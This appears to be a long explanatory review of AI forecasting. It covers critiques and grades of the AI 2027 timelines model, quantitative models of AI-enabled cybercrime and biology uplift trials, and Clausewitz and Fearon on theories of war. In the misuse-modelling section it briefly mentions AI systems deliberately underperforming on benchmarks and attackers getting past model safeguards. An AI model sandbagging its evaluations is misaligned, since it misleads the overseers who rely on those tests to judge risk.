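The model also assumed that each doubling took exactly 10 per cent less time than the last. At 5 per cent, the asymptote would come after 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would come after 30. The forecasters gave a range for the length of the first doubling but not for this percentage, which matters at least as much. Lifland later told AXRP that they had simply picked a value that seemed roughly reasonable.

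### Text, code and rival curves

Some of titotal's objections concern how *AI 2027* presented its model to readers. A graph on the website, which team members also shared elsewhere, did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, but the code used 10 per cent. After comparing the graph with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, Lifland agreed that it was not representative.

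The authors' preferred method had a similar problem. The write-up described fitting a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human. The code instead used dates entered by the forecasters, and Lifland said the curve had informed their choice. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the write-up's tables, but still thought most readers would get the wrong idea.

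Even the "exponential" version of the model accelerates, because the code adds a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every version. When titotal ran that speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster. This test is useful for any takeoff model because it requires only the model and the modellers' existing beliefs.

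titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with the same METR measurements, given a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. He endorses none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 per cent less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with AI speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
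| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | never | never |

Eleven data points were too few to decide between curves with three or more adjustable parameters. In August 2026 the *AI 2027* team still expected even an easier coding milestone to come later, so if the lower threshold is the right one, the two steepest curves have already failed. The other four are still possible, and their predictions range from 2027 to never.

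### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They accepted that the graph was misleading and agreed to clarify the write-up. They also dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had shown that, if anything, the shorter delay meant underlying progress was slower than the release dates suggested.

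The AI 2027 team maintained that the exercise was worthwhile. They argued that data don't exist for many of the things that matter, such as how much AI will speed up AI research, and that leaving those things out would not make a forecast more accurate. When a model is published, even a flawed one, others can also see where the numbers came from and improve on it. The criticism itself supports this, because titotal could find the errors only by reading published code. But this defence justifies only publishing the model. It doesn't answer titotal's strongest objection, which was to people basing life decisions, such as whether to change careers, on the model's dates.

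Lifland later explained a more consequential error on the AXRP podcast. The original model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. This left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the *β* of Jones's equation. Correcting it was one of the main reasons the team's next model gave later dates.

That model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, starts its simulation in the 2010s so that its authors can calibrate it against past progress. It also gives a large role to research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AIs' taste enough to multiply research effort by 10 to the power *M*, and the next tenfold gain requires 10 to the power *β* times as much accumulated research. Progress then accelerates without extra chips if *M* is larger than *β*.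 The authors estimate *M* partly by surveying people at AI companies about how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. Lifland has kept the assumption that titotal criticised most, that the growth of time horizons accelerates, but has made it less rigid. He now gives a 90 per cent probability to some form of acceleration, with a wide range for its strength.

### The predictions for 2025

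In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first months with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each numerical prediction, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. If a measure took a year to improve as much as the scenario predicted for six months, it would score 50 per cent. Overall, they estimated that progress was roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

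The largest clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. Other forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 88 per cent by the end of the year when the result was 81. OpenAI's revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, about four months later than that of its fictional counterpart.

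Uplift (how much AI speeds up AI software research) was well behind AI 2027's forecast, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that when they wrote the story, METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. The low grade may be too harsh, because uplift did grow during 2025, though by the end of the year it had only reached about the level they had assumed for the start.

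The story also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. The difference also matters to the plot, much of which involves AI that the public hasn't seen. Lifland thinks a closer race would shrink the gap between the AI a company uses internally and what the public can see.

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Actual progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 66 per cent of the pace in the erroneous graph.

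The result also depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on pace, so counting every prediction equally gives compute nearly half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the categories because they are much less sure what a given amount of compute will achieve than how much there will be. That is reasonable, but the choice can move the start of takeoff by up to 11 months. The story's takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 84 per cent of the story's pace, it would begin in May 2027, and at 58 per cent it would begin in April 2028.

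The authors were also grading their own predictions. They published the full spreadsheet, so others can check the calculations, but for uplift and the size of the largest training run they had to estimate both the prediction and the outcome. They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. They acknowledge that some of these were easy. For example, the story's description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

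### The 2026 revisions

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

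In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to between 70 and 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo uses 75 per cent, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. The new grade is not directly comparable with February's because the team dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those scores, SWE-bench, was among the worst misses in February, so dropping it may explain part of the increase.

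AI 2027's section on mid-2026 did worse than its earlier ones. The Chinese government in the story brings the country's AI companies into a single project and makes acquiring compute a priority, but the authors see no sign that this has happened. They think the story was roughly right to put Chinese models about six months behind. Their blog cites a gap of about seven months, while the version of the same update that Lifland and colleagues cross-posted cites four.

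In the August update, the team also relied less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. The team now prefers to measure coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. Requiring an uplift of 40 would add only about five months.

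Present uplift is harder to estimate. METR's measurements ranged from 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought they were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. With the other estimates unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030 if present uplift is 1.04 and in autumn 2027 if it is 4. The doubling time is based partly on comparing that survey with an earlier one, in which the median answer was 1.25. The earlier figure came from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two may not measure quite the same thing.

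A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three separate teams had produced the estimates, but the same people chose the inputs for every method, and all three methods use the same model of how AI inputs will grow. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs.

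They also found that, until recently, the model left out the time needed to train a new AI system with better algorithms. Adding this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland still moves his own forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes he hasn't found. He did the same in 2025, when the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead similarly cut the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

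All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. This makes them clearer but harder to score. If governments intervened and the automated coder arrived late, the delay would count against the forecast only if someone could estimate how much of it the intervention had caused. The August revision is the latest timelines post on the AI Futures Project's blog. The only newer entry, from early October, is Kokotajlo's Senate testimony.

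### A scenario that is not a forecast

In July 2026, the group published its next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Unlike *AI 2027*, it describes what the authors think governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The authors call this a recommendation and say they find it plausible enough to aim for.

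*AI 2040* still works through events step by step. While writing it, Lifland told AXRP that a scenario forces its authors to decide what the rules of an international agreement would be and how each party would respond to them. *AI 2027* tried to predict what governments would do, and its slowdown ending let the safety work go well. *AI 2040* instead has governments act as its writers hope they will, and tries to be realistic about the technical work. Comparing its pace with real events is therefore a poor test. A better test is to look for a step at which one of the governments would have good reason to break the agreement or leave it.

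### From early pace to takeoff

The grades cover the period before *AI 2027*'s takeoff begins, when people still do most of the research. They measure whether AI ability, revenue and computing power grew about as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario has done fairly well. It predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but most of its trends went in the right direction, and its revenue forecast was slightly too low.

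People with very different views of takeoff could have made similar predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone can expect advanced AI to arrive later without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks reveal less about how close advanced AI is. The scenario's outcome is even further from being tested. As a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading pointed out, nobody can yet score claims about whether an AI system is aligned as they can score benchmark results.

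Lifland thinks the pace of progress before takeoff is some evidence about how fast takeoff will be. If coding automation comes soon, it will have needed relatively little compute and algorithmic progress, and the remaining steps to superintelligence may also need relatively little. But Kokotajlo's method of stretching the whole scenario by a single factor makes a stronger assumption, that takeoff will be slower by the same factor as the progress leading up to it.

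The growth curves from the last section show how misleading that could be. Suppose a team predicts the curve with *r* at 1.1, which becomes infinite in the tenth year, but the world follows the curve with *r* at 0.9, which never does. After a year, the world has reached the level the team expected after eleven months, so the team grades progress at 91 per cent of the predicted pace. After five years, the grade is still 67 per cent.

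## How are AI misuse scenarios turned into numbers?

How much harm people will do with AI depends on more than how fast it improves. Misuse modellers estimate this harm by starting from the harm that attackers already caused without AI. They usually calculate a year's expected harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. They do this once without AI, for a baseline, and again with it.

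In this example with invented numbers, 100 gangs would each attack ten small companies a year without AI. AI draws in a few more gangs, speeds up their work, makes their attacks more likely to succeed and helps them find more valuable data.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
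| Harm per success | $200,000 | $240,000 | 1.2 times |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $34.6 million | about 3.5 times |

No factor even doubles, but together they multiply the harm by about 3.5.

The errors in the four increases also multiply. Suppose each increase could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. With equal log-normal errors (errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the combined error on that scale is √4, or 2, times as large as a single one. The product could then be wrong by a factor of 2², or 4, so the harm with AI could be anywhere from about $9 million to $138 million. The bottom of this range is below the baseline, so the modeller couldn't be sure that AI made things worse. If the errors all move together, the product could be wrong by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, and the range runs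 from about $2 million to $553 million.

Errors move together when the estimates share a source. An expert who overrates AI will probably overestimate all four increases.

### Scenarios, baselines and indicators

Two companion papers from December 2025, written largely by researchers at SaferAI, turn this calculation into a full procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure, and Murray and colleagues apply it to cybercrime.

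The modellers described each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. They cut the roughly 560 possible combinations to nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic or near-identical ones. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the results can't show how much AI helps the average cybercriminal.

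The baselines come from security companies, police forces, government agencies and the specialist press, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. These records are patchy because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the modellers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

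The modellers use benchmark scores to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The modellers ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, and to estimate a factor for attackers with full access to that system. Repeating the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from benchmark score to risk.

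Turning a misuse scenario into numbers takes a lot of work. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, every expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made their estimates alone, discussed them, and then revised them. For the other scenarios, the modellers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

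### The network

The modellers combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and an arrow from one box to another means the first affects the probabilities in the second. Here the arrows lead from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the stages of the attack and the damage. Entering a higher score changes the probabilities in all the boxes that depend on it.

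The overall chance of success depends on how the stages are combined. Suppose there are two routes into a company's network, with success chances of 30 and 20 per cent. An attacker who can try both independently has a chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 per cent, of getting in. If trying one route rules out the other, the best chance is 30 per cent. If the attacker needs both, the chance is 6 per cent.

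An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so small improvements to each stage compound. If an attack has eight stages and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time once the previous one has, the whole attack succeeds 17 per cent of the time. Raising each stage to 85 per cent raises that to 27 per cent, about 1.6 times as high.

To get a range for the total harm, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Using a single expert for each calculation keeps an optimist's estimates together, which accounts for some of the error those estimates share.

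The model can't account for a mistake that all the experts make. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of benchmark scores that are too low, either because the testers failed to bring out an AI system's full ability or because the system deliberately underperformed. Every scenario would then underestimate the risk. The modellers haven't included this possibility, but they expect it would matter more than any other parameter if they did.

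### What the nine models found

With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI system that could do every benchmark task. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Of the four factors, the largest contributor to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

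The largest increase with current AI was for phishing by amateurs, but neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts based their estimates on AI's ability to research victims and write personalised emails. That reasoning may well be right, but it comes from general knowledge about AI and has little to do with the benchmark scores.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other is a side effect of how the method handles ranges. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the mean as

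$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $21 million, which gives a mean of $5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the damage would most likely be $3 million, with a range of $1 million to $5 million. The most likely damage has risen by half, but the mean has fallen to $3 million because the new range leaves out the very expensive cases. The simulated experts often did give narrower ranges than the baseline, so the two falls are only weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

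Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated estimates for the ransomware scenario that had both. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. For quantities, they were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The estimates from the other eight models may therefore be too low.

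The human estimates also have problems. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing. Experts whose estimates were further from the group's should have given wider ranges. Some clearly did, but for others distance from the group and range width were almost unrelated.

All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total losses, so no single measurement would reduce it as much as in Tadepalli's takeoff simulations, where learning one quantity would remove nearly half of the uncertainty.

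### From benchmark score to real help

The weakest step is converting benchmark scores into estimates of real uplift. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two, and say that controlled studies of attackers with and without AI would be better where possible. The closest existing studies are in biology.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on screen-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with the novices, who weren't getting the models' best answers.

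In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading language models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

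AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

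A misuse model that applied the typical gain of 1.4 to each of the three core tasks would give a combined gain of about 2.7. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives only 1.32 for the core sequence. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1.4 is a prediction for a new task of the same kind, but they show why multiplying a typical gain along a chain of tasks is risky.

The trial also tested the kind of estimate that misuse modellers ask specialists for. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, were the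 closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. The specialists were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the success rate, as the median forecast implied.

### Why the trial and the benchmarks disagree

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Another is that the AI gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the research groups SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, it is already shrinking, while a lack of manual skill may take longer to overcome. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*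 (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely too much on lack of manual skill as a barrier, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

The trial differed from a real attack in ways that bias the result in both directions. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also limited the trial to eight weeks and gave participants just four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. He also points out that the trial covered only one threat model, novices doing laboratory work, and that it would be much harder to study how AI helps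 teams of experts.

Four new leading AI models came out while the trial was running, so its results were out of date by the time it ended. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the trial to conclude that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work.

Anthropic's tests fit that pattern. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), the company found no benefit from AI in a 2024 experiment on basic biology procedures. In a later test, people who had two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons scored higher and made fewer important errors with Claude Opus 4 than with the internet alone. But the later test also used a newer model, so the type of task may not fully explain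 the difference.

Even an accurate measure of uplift would not directly show how much harm to expect. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median forecast would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that novices succeeded 25 per cent of the time with AI and 5 per cent without it. A fivefold increase in novices' success would slightly more than double the forecast risk. That would be the result if a third of the original risk grew fivefold and the rest, such as accidents in professional laboratories, stayed the same.

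### Misuse on record

Real cases avoid the artificial conditions of a trial, but they rarely reveal all four factors. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. According to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarized New York Times reporting, some recent requests about pathogens appear to have come from state laboratories. In the same summary, Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy says chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk.

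Blocked requests give a modeller some evidence of how many people might attempt misuse. They give almost no evidence of the chance of success, because the company stopped them. They also give almost none about attempts that the company missed or that used other companies' models. Nor do they establish intent, since the same research can have a legitimate purpose.

There is more evidence about cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a study that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, and cites Anthropic's November 2025 report on what the company called the first AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. In the espionage model, current AI reduced expected losses, and the simulated experts thought it would mostly hinder skilled spies. The reported campaign is a reason to doubt both, though one campaign can't establish the average effect.

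### What the models leave out

The cyber models do not include defenders improving their security in response to AI. In the invented example, if better defences brought the success rate back down to 5 per cent, harm would increase by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 3.5. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others can add defences to the models later. This argument is more convincing for the next year than for the next ten. Governments are already responding in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

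The models also assume that attackers can use an AI system's full capabilities. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that people still get past the safeguards on leading models. They suggest adding a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, as safeguards improve.

Attackers may also switch to different targets. The nine scenarios include two pairs that test whether AI would help the same kind of attacker move from a small target to a large one. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this, and the results for the infrastructure pair were mixed. The calculation fails for an attack that has never happened, because multiplying zero attackers by any increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues accept that such attacks need a different method.

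Attackers and defenders can both fail for organisational reasons, such as gangs falling out or companies ignoring alarms. The models don't represent these failures separately, though they are part of what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, and they treat each stage of an attack as a complete success or a complete failure. To account for friction, the modellers avoid dividing an attack too finely. An expert who estimates the chance of getting into a network can draw on experience of everything that goes wrong, but an expert who estimates the chance that a single technique works may not. This helps only if the experience still applies once AI is involved.

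Some attacks will be missing from the list. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for the chance that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has modelled, but both papers set it to zero for simplicity. The omission makes little difference when the listed routes are likely to work. But if they have only a 1 per cent chance of success and the missing ones have 5 per cent, the model captures about a sixth of the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that new kinds of attack are probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption is reasonable for everyday cybercrime, where losses come from many similar attacks, but poor for catastrophes, where a single unfamiliar attack could cause most of the harm.

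Extreme losses make average damage hard to estimate, even for familiar attacks. The experts estimate this average and their uncertainty about it, but few people can judge intuitively how much a very rare disaster should add to the average. Both papers recommend modelling extreme losses separately. How much anyone can infer about them from a short record is another statistical question.

The modellers also hope to test their numbers, and plan to publish predictions before cyber uplift studies take place. One of their ransomware models already predicts that once AI can do every BountyBench task, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt a victim's data and steal it. Security companies could check this. But the prediction could fail even if AI made every gang more productive, because criminals' habits change for other reasons too. The Clop gang, for example, was known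 for attacks of this kind but now increasingly just steals the data.

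## Why do historians distrust tidy theories of war?

In *On War*, which his widow published after his death in 1831, Clausewitz attacked the military writers of his day for believing that calculation could tell a general how to win. His idea of friction, the accidents and delays that separate real war from war on paper, was part of that argument. Later critics have made similar complaints about much more careful theories, and have added some that would not have occurred to him.

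### Angles and interior lines

Dietrich Heinrich von Bülow, a former Prussian officer, published the purest of these systems in 1799. Armies then drew much of their food and ammunition from depots, and Bülow called the line of depots behind an army its base. The further the army marched from its base, the easier it was for an enemy to get behind it. Bülow measured the danger by drawing a line from each end of the base to the army's objective. He considered the advance sound if the two lines met at an angle of at least 90 degrees.

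If the base is 200 kilometres long and the army marches straight out from its midpoint, under the rule it can advance 100 kilometres. At 173 kilometres the angle has shrunk to 60 degrees. Napoleon's armies went much further and won, largely because they took food from the country they crossed. But in 1812 he lost most of an army in Russia, partly for lack of supplies. Bülow was right that supply was a real problem, but his angle was a poor way to measure it.

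Clausewitz explains, without naming Bülow, how the measure went wrong. An army needs food, replacements, safe communications with home and a way to retreat. Bülow represented all of these by the single idea of a base, then the base by its length, and finally the length by the angle. Each substitution left out information, so two armies could have the same angle behind them even if one had a paved road and the other a mountain track.

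Antoine-Henri de Jomini, a Swiss officer who served on Napoleon's staff, had a better principle of bringing the greater force to bear at the decisive point. Interior lines were one way to do this. An army of 60,000 standing between two enemy armies of 40,000 each is outnumbered overall, but if it moves quickly, it can fight each one separately with a three-to-two advantage.

This works only if the first enemy stands and fights. In the autumn of 1813, Napoleon held a central position in Germany, but the armies around him agreed to retreat whenever he came in person and to attack his marshals instead. They wore his forces down, then closed in and beat him at Leipzig.

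Clausewitz has three objections to all such systems. First, they rely on fixed quantities, although everything in war varies and commanders act on unreliable information, which Clausewitz compares to objects seen in fog or moonlight. Second, they cover only material forces, although courage, fear and the commander's character affect every action. Third, they cover only one side's activity, although each side is constantly responding to the other. The third objection is the hardest to meet with better data, because a theory deals with classes of cases and an enemy's reaction to a particular move is highly specific to that case.

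He accepts that morale can be studied. Soldiers know from experience that a surprise or an attack from behind frightens troops, and he thinks a theory has to account for such effects as real quantities. He also accepts that studying numbers alone is useful, as long as nobody then treats numerical superiority as the whole secret of war.

### Friction and nonlinearity

Clausewitz illustrates friction with a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey before nightfall. There are no fresh horses at the post station, the country turns hilly, the roads are bad, and he is glad to arrive at all. An army has the same trouble many times over, because any one of the individuals in it can cause a delay.

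Part of this is arithmetic. If a dawn attack needs twenty units in position, and each has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, all twenty will be there on only 36 per cent of mornings. A staff officer could allow for that if delays were independent, as the calculation assumes. But in a real army, a late battalion blocks the road for the guns behind it, and the infantry hesitates without the guns.

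In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, Beyerchen (1992) argues that interactions like these are central to the book. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole equals the sum of its parts, so an analyst can solve the parts separately and add up the answers. A nonlinear system breaks at least one of these rules, and defeat as Clausewitz describes it breaks both. A beaten army loses morale, so men desert and abandon their weapons, which lowers morale further, and the damage grows faster than the size of the battle.

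Some nonlinear systems are also extremely sensitive to where they start. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 give 0.088 and 0.069 after five rounds, but 0.043 and 0.620 after ten. The rule involves no randomness, yet someone who measured the starting value to two decimal places could not have predicted the tenth result.

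Beyerchen uses this to separate kinds of chance that readers of Clausewitz tend to confuse. When a great many small causes act at once, they produce a stable average that statistics can handle, so an army can estimate how many horses will lose a shoe on a march. When a system magnifies one small cause, the outcome depends on the history of the particular case, and statistics can't help the army predict which lost shoe will matter.

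The image he uses most is from Clausewitz, who wanted a theory that would hover between popular passion, chance and government policy like an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum swinging above three real magnets obeys Newton's laws, but nobody can reproduce its path. An observer can still predict the general kind of motion and that the pendulum will come to rest.

Beyerchen says he is not claiming that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. His article is persuasive about *On War* but weaker as evidence about war itself, because showing that wars are sensitive to small initial differences would require running the same war twice from nearly identical beginnings. The article also leaves room for theory, since general patterns may survive even though nonlinearity rules out exact forecasts of a campaign's course.

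### A bargain both sides should prefer

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers a clean theory that meets one of Clausewitz's objections, because each side takes into account what the other will do. Fearon asks why states fight at all. War brings losses to both sides, so they would do better to agree in advance on the result they expect.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to each side, measured as shares of the territory's value. If the states are neutral about risk, A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer a settlement that gives A the share *x* whenever

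$$p-c_A < x < p+c_B$$

With *p* at 0.6, *c*<sub>A</sub> at 0.10 and *c*<sub>B</sub> at 0.15, war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 is better than war for both. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two costs, 0.25, whatever the value of *p*. So an unequal balance of power only moves the range, which means the weaker side should accept less, and is not in itself a reason for war.

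Something must then stop the two from finding or keeping a bargain, and Fearon finds three possibilities.

One is private information, combined with a motive to lie about it. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.15 or only 0.05, and B gives way when fighting and conceding are equally good for it. A tough B, with the lower cost, would fight rather than let A have more than 0.65, while a weak B would let A have up to 0.75. A can safely demand 0.65, or it can demand 0.75 and risk a war worth 0.50 to it. The bigger demand is worth more on average if A thinks B is more than 60 per cent likely to be weak. At 70 per cent, a rational A will accept a 30 per cent chance of a war that neither side wants. Asking B won't help, since a weak B would also claim to be tough. B can make its claim believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but that can make war more likely.

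States may also agree on the odds of winning and still fail to strike a bargain because neither trusts the other to keep it. Suppose attacking first gives a large advantage, so that A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will strike unless its share of what is in dispute is at least 0.65, and B will strike unless A's share is at most 0.60. No share satisfies both, so although both would be better off at peace, neither can commit to it. A declining state faces a similar commitment problem with a rising one. Even if it doesn't expect an attack, it may fight now because it fears the terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

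Finally, the states may be unable to divide what they are disputing. If they are quarrelling over whose prince takes a throne, A's share is either 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.50 and 0.75. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war to fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

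### What the model leaves unexplained

If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, A will demand at least 0.70 and B will concede at most 0.65, so they will fight. Fearon holds that fully rational leaders could disagree like this only if they had different information, because the same evidence should lead them to the same odds.

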